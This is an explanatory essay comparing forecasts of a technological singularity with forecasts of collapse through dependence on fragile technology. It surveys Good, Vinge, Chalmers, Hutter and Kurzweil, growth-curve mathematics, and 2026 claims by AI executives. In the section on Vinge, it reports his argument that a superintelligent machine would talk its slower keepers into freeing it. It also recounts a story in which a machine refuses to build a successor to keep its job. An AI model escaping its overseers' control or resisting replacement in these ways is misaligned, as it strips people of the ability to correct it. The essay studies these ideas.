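# The technological singularity and collapse through dependence on fragile technology: the competing accounts

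## What the two forecasts say

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast or too strange to predict. The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who helped to design the first electronic computers. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life that came with it. History seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

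Ulam paraphrases von Neumann's remark in one sentence and does not date the conversation. He mentions neither thinking machines nor a mechanism, so the remark supports less than its fame suggests. Von Neumann's authority adds little. Ulam credits him with good forecasts of the Second World War, but adds that he then wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately.

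Other writers argue that societies are coming to rely on computer systems that are too unreliable to depend on, and that a bad enough failure could make the societies collapse along with the systems. Both groups assume that technology will keep developing, but they disagree about whether ability or weakness will build up as it does.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

People who argue about the singularity are often arguing about different things. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

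One school uses "singularity" to mean runaway self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion. This is the statistician I. J. Good's idea that machines will design better machines, which will design still better ones. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence feeds back on itself. The strong claim is that the process takes off like a nuclear chain reaction if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 1.1, a hundred improvements lead to 110 more, then 121, without end. At 0.9, they lead to 90, then 81, and the chain dies out after about 900 further improvements in all.

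Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularized the word, describes the singularity as a limit to prediction. He argues that humans have been the cleverest things on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that the future will be different in kind once they no longer are. The strong form of this claim is that nobody can foresee anything beyond that point. Yudkowsky illustrates it with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as it did.

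The third meaning is steady acceleration, which Yudkowsky associates mainly with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In this view, technological change accelerates further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming. Believers in the strong version add that progress follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. Vinge's school holds that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. The forecaster also assumes that progress keeps its old pace after much faster minds take over the research, which Good's school denies.

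Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity", though Vinge (2005), in notes for a talk, pointed readers back to Ulam. Vinge also explained the choice of word in those notes. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular behavior breaks down, and Vinge stressed that nothing has to become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

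### Three growth curves

The schools also have different shapes of growth in mind. The rows below are invented figures for something that starts at size 1.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | no value |
| S-shaped | 1 | 4 | 14 | 39 | 72 | 91 | 98 |

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period of time, here doubling it each year. The quantity becomes enormous but remains finite at every date. The steady-acceleration school usually uses this curve.

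In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size. In the table it is about 8% a year at size 1 and 50% a year at size 6. The first doubling takes six years, the second three, and the third a year and a half. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into twelve years, and at year 12 the formula has no value. The hyperbolic row stays below the exponential one until about a day before the end. Vinge's reading list includes a 2001 paper by Johansen and Sornette on this kind of finite-time singularity in world population and economic indices. No real population becomes infinite, so a good hyperbolic fit is a reason to think that the trend must break before a certain date, but it doesn't show what the break will be.

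Growth from a chain reaction of improvements is exponential if every generation of machines takes the same time to build, and hyperbolic if the build time shrinks by a fixed proportion with each generation. Vinge's limit to prediction depends on how intelligent the machines are, whatever the growth curve.

S-shaped growth begins like exponential growth and then flattens as it nears a ceiling, which in the table is 100. Many critics of the singularity expect technology to behave this way. Up to year 4 the S-shaped row is hard to tell from the exponential one, and real measurements are noisier than these, so a record of rapid growth is not enough to show which curve technology is following. Growth in the S-shaped row is fastest a little before year 7. The Extropians, a circle of technological optimists, once defined the singularity as the moment when development is at its fastest and about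 to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this definition gives no reason why the moment should matter.

### Has it already begun?

In 2026 two leaders of AI companies announced that the singularity had started. Whether they were right depends heavily on how the word is defined.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). ABC News explained the term as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, which is the runaway meaning. Altman's own description sounds more like steady acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described an exponential curve on which no single moment stands out as the tipping point. In a June 2025 essay, he wrote that humanity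 was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started", so he has used the vocabulary of all three schools.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, defined his terms more carefully in a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on October 17. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) contains the text. He describes the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up, and he believes that 2026 brought convincing evidence that it had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), a *Fortune* cover story, uses nearly the same definition.

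Clark's claim about acceleration is reasonable but not yet well supported. He reports that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, and that AI systems have proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems and helped to design drugs now in trials. The code figure comes from the company itself and measures effort better than results. The scientific examples show AI contributing to leading research in several fields, which is a large change, but they do not show that science as a whole has sped up. Clark expects that general speed-up in the coming years.

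The announcement looks premature if it is read as a claim that runaway self-improvement is under way. Clark says only that AI "is contributing to its own development". In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, issued an alarmed public warning about self-improving AI, but even he described it as still in the future. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang thought that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. The same month the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, told readers to prepare for the possibility that full-strength self-improvement might come in 2027 and for the possibility that it might take longer.

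The idea of the singularity as a limit to prediction fits Clark's forecast worst. He quoted Vinge's line that the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded", but then gave his audience a model's projection. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's internal models put the US economy at $44 trillion by 2030 under certain conditions, against just over $30 trillion now. The figure may turn out badly wrong, but Clark had not given up on forecasting. The article, published by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which was relaying Reuters, defines "singularity" as AI development outpacing human control. That is a claim about safety, since AI could escape human control even if progress were slow, or stay under control even if it were fast.

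People who agree on what the singularity means can still disagree about whether it has begun. For *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) asked two South African experts about Altman's claim, and they accepted the same test but reached different verdicts. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours, from a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose beginning and end people may dispute. We would therefore expect disagreement about the starting date in a soft takeoff, but we would expect it just as much if no takeoff were happening and two companies were overstating the abilities of products they sell.

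### The forecast of collapse

The opposing forecast is that society will collapse because it depends on fragile technology, and it does not require machines smarter than people. Each new computer system makes some activity cheaper or better, so people adopt it and abandon the older method. Eventually food, money and power all depend on software and networks that few people understand and that fail in ways nobody planned for. Sooner or later a shock occurs that these systems cannot withstand, and by then the older methods are no longer available to replace them.

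*The Fragile World Hypothesis*, by the policy researcher David Manheim, argues that such weakness grows with technology unless people work against it, and uses farming as an example. An efficient farm once needed a family to run it, a blacksmith to make plows and horseshoes, and draft animals. Losing any of these would eventually have stopped the work, but the list was short, substitutes existed, and a farmer could borrow from neighbors, who rarely had the same trouble at the same time. A modern farm needs satellite positioning, the chips in its machinery and the factories that make them, and an internet connection to remote servers that analyze its data. If the servers go down, a corn grower may not know how much to water, or may be unable to irrigate at all. A dairy farmer whose stock records exist only online may not know what feed to order, and may end up unable to feed the cows. Neighbors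 who use the same servers cannot help.

Four terms need separating here, because a good deal of loose argument slides from one to the next.

People depend on a system if they could not make up for its loss in time by other means. A dairy farmer whose inventory software fails could rebuild the inventory on paper in a month, but the cows need feed this week. A farmer who also keeps a ledger uses the same software without depending on it.

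Fragility is the tendency of a system to fail suddenly and badly under a shock it was not designed for. It differs from frequent failure, since a system can run perfectly for ten years and still be very fragile. A pump that breaks every month and takes an hour to mend is unreliable but not fragile.

An outage is a temporary loss of service, after which the same system comes back. The cows may go hungry for a day, and the farmer may lose money, but next week the farm works as it did before.

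Collapse is much rarer and much worse than an outage. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter used the word for a rapid and lasting loss of a society's established level of social and political complexity, with fewer specialized trades, less long-distance trade, and a government with less reach. Even an expensive outage leads to collapse only if the failure spreads and outlasts people's ability to repair it, and anyone who predicts collapse should explain how that would happen. Manheim judges that the risk on the farm is probably not yet critical, though he thinks that dependence is growing.

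### Four possible outcomes

The singularity and collapse forecasts are answers to two different questions, and the answers can combine in four ways. An argument against the singularity is therefore not in itself an argument for collapse.

A singularity could come without a collapse through dependence on fragile technology. Altman expects this when he calls the change "hugely positive". But such a singularity could still be a disaster. Wang fears that people will lose control of machines that work extremely well. Vinge was hopeful on balance. He called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic scenario in view, but added that it could itself be a catastrophe.

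Collapse could happen without a singularity if fragile systems fail before any machine can take over invention. A society that had lost its chip factories and power grids would have trouble building the machines that a singularity requires.

Both forecasts could come true, in either order. A collapse can be lasting without being permanent, so a society might recover over generations and later reach a singularity. Or the singularity might come first and leave people dependent on systems that no one can understand, which then fail. In a hard takeoff, the two could happen close together. Vinge compared the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it may well be impossible to plan for rationally.

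Both forecasts could be wrong. Growth could flatten into an S-curve, and outages could continue without causing a collapse. Vinge sketched a version of this in which "Murphy's Law trumps Moore's Law", and bad software prevents the singularity without ending civilization. He supposes that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so making hardware ten times better adds one step of improvement, and making it a thousand times better adds only three. Large software projects fail, demand for faster chips disappears, and people end up living among programs thousands of years old.

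If the singularity and collapse are independent, lowering the chance of one does not change the chance of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the singularity a 40% chance this century and collapse a 10% chance. The chances are then 36% for a singularity alone, 6% for collapse alone, 4% for both and 54% for neither. If new evidence cuts the chance of a singularity to 5%, the chance of neither rises to about 86%, and the chance of collapse stays at 10%. It would change only if one outcome made the other more or less likely.

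## Good and Vinge: machines that design better machines

The forecast of a runaway singularity rests largely on one paragraph from 1965, though parts of the idea are older. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the best-known account of how this might happen, in which machines take over the work of designing machines.

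### Good's argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. He concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

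The explosion does not depend on docility, because a disobedient machine could design successors as well as an obedient one could. If the machine were disobedient, people would badly need another invention to control it.

Good's passage leaves two steps open, although the technology site Gizmodo has called it "a simple and elegant proof". First, it compares the machine with one clever man, but large organizations design computers. A machine that outdoes every individual engineer might still do worse than a company of ten thousand. A defender can answer that people could copy the machine ten thousand times. The second gap is harder to close, because Good never says how much better each machine would be than the one before. If the gains shrink quickly enough, the machines' abilities level off.

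Good answered two objections of his day. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for this figure, although his argument starts from a machine already well past human level. The second objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognize it.

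Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He expected it to be a very large artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment and handled ordinary language well, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters connecting its parts. Apart from the radios, this describes the leading AI systems of the 2020s fairly well. He was wrong about the date, but that counts little against him because he had claimed only better than even odds. His accuracy about the design doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will follow.

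Good was also unsure that people would benefit. In his opening sentence, he wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early, but he later allowed that the human race might become redundant. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

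### Vinge's four routes

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) widened the claim from machines to any intelligence greater than human, and described four ways it might arise. Computers might "wake up". Large computer networks and their users might wake up together. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building AI, because nature has already solved the hardest problems in making a mind.

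All the routes except biology depend largely on better hardware. Because hardware had improved steadily for decades, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had already been making the same prediction for thirty years, so he also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that window remain. The hardware trend is weak evidence for his forecast, since fast computers need software to match, and he expected the software to involve "lots of false starts".

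Vinge thought that progress would speed up afterward for much the same reason it did when humans appeared. Other animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out plans in their heads. Minds that could run such trials much faster still would open a similar gap, and they could also work on the next generation of minds. But if nobody managed to automate the design work, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off and no runaway to occur.

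Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind to argue that prediction fails beyond the singularity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-level mind running very fast, and we can roughly imagine what it would do. A strongly superhuman mind differs in kind. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, running at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight. If not, people who try to predict what strongly superhuman minds would do are in the dog's position. He also cites science fiction writers, who had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead and now felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer. This is weak evidence, because writers who expect superhuman minds soon will naturally find it hard to write about the period afterward.

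Vinge nevertheless predicted that the docile machine in Good's proviso would not stay docile. He compared it to a person locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. Each day for the keepers would give the prisoner about 2,700 years to think of "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. He also thought strict built-in rules would fail, because they would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favor the rivals. He can hold both positions because it is often easier to foresee what a stronger mind can achieve than how it will do it. For example, a spectator who has no idea of Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to win.

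### Soft and hard takeoffs

In 1993 Vinge thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye". By 2005 he treated its speed as an open question and allowed for either a soft takeoff over years or a hard one within days.

A hard takeoff would have no obvious precursors. Vinge imagined it starting as a side effect of some innocent experiment, as a marketing coup, or as the climax of an arms race, and he found it very hard to be optimistic about it. He hoped for a soft takeoff and suggested working toward one by amplifying human intelligence, so that researchers could keep up with events for longer. He accepted his friend Mike Gannis's objection that people carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" in their brains, and that machines designed from scratch might be much less destructive.

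We should be able to see a soft takeoff coming, for instance in research that speeds up from year to year. A hard takeoff would come without such warning, so a decade without acceleration is hardly evidence against one. This makes the hard version difficult to refute, but it also leaves little reason to believe in it apart from the general argument for an intelligence explosion.

### Chalmers's three premises

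Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the argument into a formal one, so that critics would have to say which part they reject. A philosopher of mind, he uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He has three premises, and each holds only if no "defeater" gets in the way:

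1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concludes that AI++ will arrive before too long unless a defeater prevents it. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is much more cautious than Vinge's. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it better than even odds by 2100.

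He gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to imitate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan should be able to do it faster.

The second premise, which Chalmers calls the extension premise, depends on how engineers create the first human-level AI. If they use programming, machine learning or artificial evolution, they can probably improve the program or extend the training to get a more intelligent system. Chalmers calls such methods extendible. Human reproduction is not extendible, because improving the process of conception does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software has a similar limitation, because a more accurate copy is not more intelligent. The premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010,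 since developers build today's leading systems by machine learning and keep releasing better ones. A critic could still argue that human intelligence happens to lie at a ceiling, or at the limit of what people can build, but Chalmers finds neither possibility very plausible.

The third premise, amplification, is Good's explosion. Chalmers supposes that each machine designs a successor better than itself by at least a fixed step. If each step is a 10% gain, forty-nine steps multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many machines follow. To rule out shrinking gains, he needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

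Defeaters are whatever stops people or machines from using their abilities. Some are circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money, and others are motives. People may not want to build such machines, governments may try to prevent it, or the machines may decide that creating successors is against their own interests. Chalmers considers motives the most likely obstacle, but he doubts that anyone could keep up a ban indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to ban the machines, because a ban would raise the chance that a foreign power built them first.

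The argument concerns only what happens if nothing gets in the way. Disasters count as obstacles, or "defeaters", so a collapse would not refute it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people should talk less about the singularity and more about their dependence on the Internet. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave thousands to think about the Internet.

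### The growth equation

Everything so far leaves the pace of improvement open. Let I stand for the intelligence of the best machines, on some scale that makes it a number, and suppose that

dI/dt = k × I^p

The left side is the rate at which intelligence rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. If intelligence doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 1.41 at p = 0.5, by 2 at p = 1 and by 4 at p = 2. In the table, k is 0.1 a year and I starts at 1, so intelligence initially grows at 10% a year in all three cases.

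| Year | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9.9 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 4 |
| p = 1 | 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| p = 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | no value | no value |

At p = 0.5, the percentage growth rate falls as intelligence rises, reaching 5% by year 20. At p = 1, the rate stays at 10%, which is ordinary exponential growth. At p = 2, the rate rises and growth is hyperbolic. The first doubling takes five years, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and the formula diverges at year 10.

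Good's premises hold in all three rows. Every machine can design a better one, and smarter machines make faster progress in absolute terms. But a hundredfold increase takes 180 years at p = 0.5, 46 years at p = 1 and 9.9 years at p = 2. A runaway like the one in the third row requires p above 1, which Good's premises alone don't guarantee. The proportionality thesis doesn't guarantee it either, because p is exactly 1 if each generation brings the same percentage gain and takes the same time to build.

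Chalmers gets a true runaway by adding a second explosion, in speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Designers that run on faster computers produce the next computers sooner. Suppose that a machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. In calendar time, the first generation takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. The later generations are hard to believe in, because intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level only at the forty-ninth, which the previous machine would have to design and build in about a quarter of a microsecond. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version, but he argues that speed and intelligence might still go far beyond human levels before reaching a physical limit.

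Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the difficulty is general. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time from one machine to the next, falls rapidly toward zero. When it can fall no further, the faster-than-exponential phase is likely to end. He also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, for example if the rate of improvement is proportional to I × log I. Evidence of faster-than-exponential growth would therefore not be enough to show that growth will reach infinity at a finite date.

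Defenders do not need growth to become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it would. They claim that growth could be hyperbolic for much of its course before some limit takes over. If that limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, this would be enough to transform the world. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that growth could be only linear, or even slower, up to the moment when machines pass human level.

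It would be hard to tell from a short record whether p is above 1. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even small increasing returns generally lead to radical growth. With the same k and starting point as before, p = 1.1 gives 2.87 after ten years, close to the 2.72 at p = 1, but the p = 1.1 curve goes to infinity in year 100. Economists therefore try to measure the returns to AI research directly.

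### Is intelligence one quantity?

The equation requires a number for intelligence, which may not exist. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained that Chalmers had refused during a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them by ranking machines on a scale of intelligence, but it does not supply the scale. It is unclear where to rank a machine that programs better than anyone alive but judges people no better than a child does.

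Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need the concept of intelligence. It needs an ability, possibly programming, that lets machines with more of it build machines with still more. If increasing this ability also increases others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, then those abilities will grow explosively too.

This is a good reply, but it weakens the conclusion, because whether an ability improves with programming becomes a separate factual question for each ability. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness, and he suspects that wisdom may follow intelligence less closely than calculation does. An explosion confined to programming would be a much smaller event than the one in Good's paper.

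Even if intelligence is one quantity, the choice of scale matters. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On his measure, every agent scores between 0 and 1, and the top score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. At face value, this upper limit makes an explosion impossible. He compares the limit to perfect play in chess, which exists but takes too much computation to use, so players can only get closer to it.

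If a chess program's score is rescaled from I to 1/(1 − I), its steady approach to perfection becomes a climb to infinity. Hutter thinks the original scale is the sensible one for chess. Rescaling can also turn an explosion into steady growth, again without changing the machines. In the p = 2 row of the table, replacing I with 1 − 1/I turns the explosion into a straight line that rises by 0.1 a year and reaches 1 in year ten.

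Chalmers saw this problem and restricted his argument to scales that match our intuitions about intelligence. Intuition may be enough to rank Einstein above a mouse, but not to determine the value of p. Hutter himself doubts that humans are close to the ceiling, so there could be much room for improvement even on a bounded scale. Recent economic models avoid the problem by measuring the efficiency of AI software, though Ord notes that they describe an explosion of labor and do not model intelligence itself.

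### Are better minds better designers?

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends heavily on the proportionality thesis, which has little support. Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their abilities relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This example shows that a small advantage in the designer can make a large difference to the product. But the thesis requires the product to be a better designer itself, and Turing's computer never designed another computer.

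Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that if each gain is exponentially smaller than the last, their total approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument assumes a minimum step, which excludes such a series. The reply is correct, but it doesn't show whether real machines would keep making steps of that size.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested a parody that tests the argument better. A superteacher would be someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, which is hard to believe. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10% better than a colleague may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that brain capacity may limit improvement anyway. He adds that a defender can argue that machine design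 is different. It may well be, since engineers can add computing power to a machine but not to a pupil. Still, the reasoning has the same form in both cases, so the form alone cannot show that machine design would lead to an explosion.

Chalmers thought that the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his 2010 paper had concentrated on it. The philosopher David Thorstad has since criticized the growth assumptions at length. Chalmers argues that even if the gains do run out, speed alone could put a machine far beyond us. It could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, even if it had no ideas that they could not have had.

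### Speed seen from inside

Hutter denies that more speed always means more intelligence. He imagines a simulated world, including its inhabitants' minds, running on faster and faster computers. The inhabitants would notice nothing, because their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together. If they had a window onto our world, they would see it slow down. People outside would see the simulated society speed up until they could no longer follow it, and its activity might eventually look like random noise. Neither group would observe an explosion of intelligence, so Hutter asks whether one would have happened at all.

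Chalmers thinks the inhabitants probably would notice. Some processes in their world would not speed up, so they would have something to compare themselves with, and better algorithms would change the quality of their thinking as well as its pace. He also suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms and then stipulating which count as intelligence. This seems right for forecasting what happens to the rest of us, because a society that did a century's research in a year could change the world whether or not its members felt any cleverer.

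The effect of an intelligence explosion on outsiders would depend on how the machines got their computing power. Hutter describes an inward explosion, in which machines turn a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, and outsiders can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, the machines keep converting more matter into computers, and outsiders soon have to compete with them for it.

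## Kurzweil: exponential trends and dated predictions

Ray Kurzweil dates his predictions by extending measured trends, some of which began before electronic computers, whereas Good and Vinge reasoned from what superhuman machines could do. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technology speeds up because people use each generation of tools to make the next one. Engineers design new chips on computers that run on the previous chips, so better chips help them finish the next design sooner. He thinks biological evolution sped up in a similar way and treats technology as its continuation.

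Any single method eventually reaches a limit, so its progress follows an S-curve. Kurzweil argues that another method then takes over, because researchers have more reason to look for one as the old method nears its limit. In the 1950s, engineers turned to transistors when they could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and cheaper. If replacements keep arriving in time, the successive S-curves form one long exponential.

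This argument lets him extend Moore's law in both directions. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census. Relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits followed, so Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, the fifth technology in the series. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to continue the trend. Manufacturers now stack some chips in layers but still make them from silicon. The wrong guess about nanotubes counts little against Kurzweil's law, which requires only that some replacement arrive.

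Kurzweil's mathematical model assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give exponential growth, the p = 1 case of the growth equation. To explain why the doubling time has shortened, Kurzweil adds spending on computers, which also grows exponentially. The growth rate itself then rises exponentially. This double exponential growth, unlike hyperbolic growth, stays finite at every date. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

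The second part of the model is the doubtful one. The neuroscientist David Linden objects that Kurzweil confuses collecting data with gaining insight. For example, sequencing a genome has become far cheaper, but understanding of genetics has grown slowly. The model's good fit to past data doesn't prove the second part, because rising spending could produce exponential growth even without better tools.

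### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known estimate is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of progress in the year 2000. He assumes the rate doubles every decade. In the table, the rate in 2000 is 1, and each year counts at the rate reached by the end of its decade.

| Decade | 2000s | 2010s | 2020s | ... | 2090s | Century |
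|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at the end | 2 | 4 | 8 | ... | 1,024 | |
| Years of progress | 20 | 40 | 80 | ... | 10,240 | 20,460 |

This method overcounts, because the rate is below its closing value for most of each decade. If the rate rises continuously, the century contains about 14,800 years of progress. Kurzweil seems to have used the closing rates, since he also expected a century of progress in 25 calendar years. The table gives the same result, with 20 years of progress from the first decade, 40 from the second and 40 from the first half of the third. With continuous growth, it would take about 30 calendar years. The difference hardly affects a claim about orders of magnitude.

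A much more important question is whether anything worth calling progress doubles every decade. *How Much Progress?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, takes progress to mean some advance in knowledge, understanding or well-being. By that definition, Kurzweil's doubling rate requires each year to bring 7% more progress than the last, and the post calls him "wildly wrong".

The same assumption gives strange results for the past. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) values the whole twentieth century at about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, which is the total if the rate doubled every decade from 1900 onward. Half of that progress then falls in the 1990s, and only about three weeks' worth falls between 1900 and 1920, the years that brought the airplane, the mass-produced car and synthetic fertilizer. Kurzweil may be measuring something real, such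 as how quickly engineers replace one computing method with another, but he can't be measuring how much technology changes people's lives.

Some of the ridicule is overstated. Kurzweil wrote that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years and the twenty after that seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, extends this series and concludes that it "quickly veers into the absurd". But the intervals don't keep halving. If the rate doubles every decade, the third block of twenty years takes about four and a half years and the fourth about three and a half, so progress never becomes infinite.

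In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to "all of technology", but by 2010 he was restricting it to information technologies, partly in answer to people who asked why razors had not gone from four blades to eight. The narrower law is easier to defend, but it no longer supports a claim about the progress of technology as a whole.

### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. If computing power doubles every year, even a thousandfold error in the estimate moves the date by only about ten years.

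Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone is not enough, but he and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier have disagreed sharply about whether software keeps pace with it. In 2005 he expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and he expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges converse with a hidden machine and a hidden person and try to tell which is which.

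Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will come sixteen years later, in 2045. He defines it as a period of technological change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, finds that he got the date largely by extrapolating hardware and guessing how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. He calculated that by 2045 machines would have about a billion times the computing power of all human brains. The choice of a billion is arbitrary, and an exponential curve has no special point that could serve as the threshold instead.

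Kurzweil expects computing power to follow the same exponential curve before and after machines reach human-level intelligence. He expects people to keep up by merging with the machines, and the resulting intelligence to remain part of human civilization. In Good's account, by contrast, an intelligence explosion begins once machines cross a threshold, and it leaves people behind.

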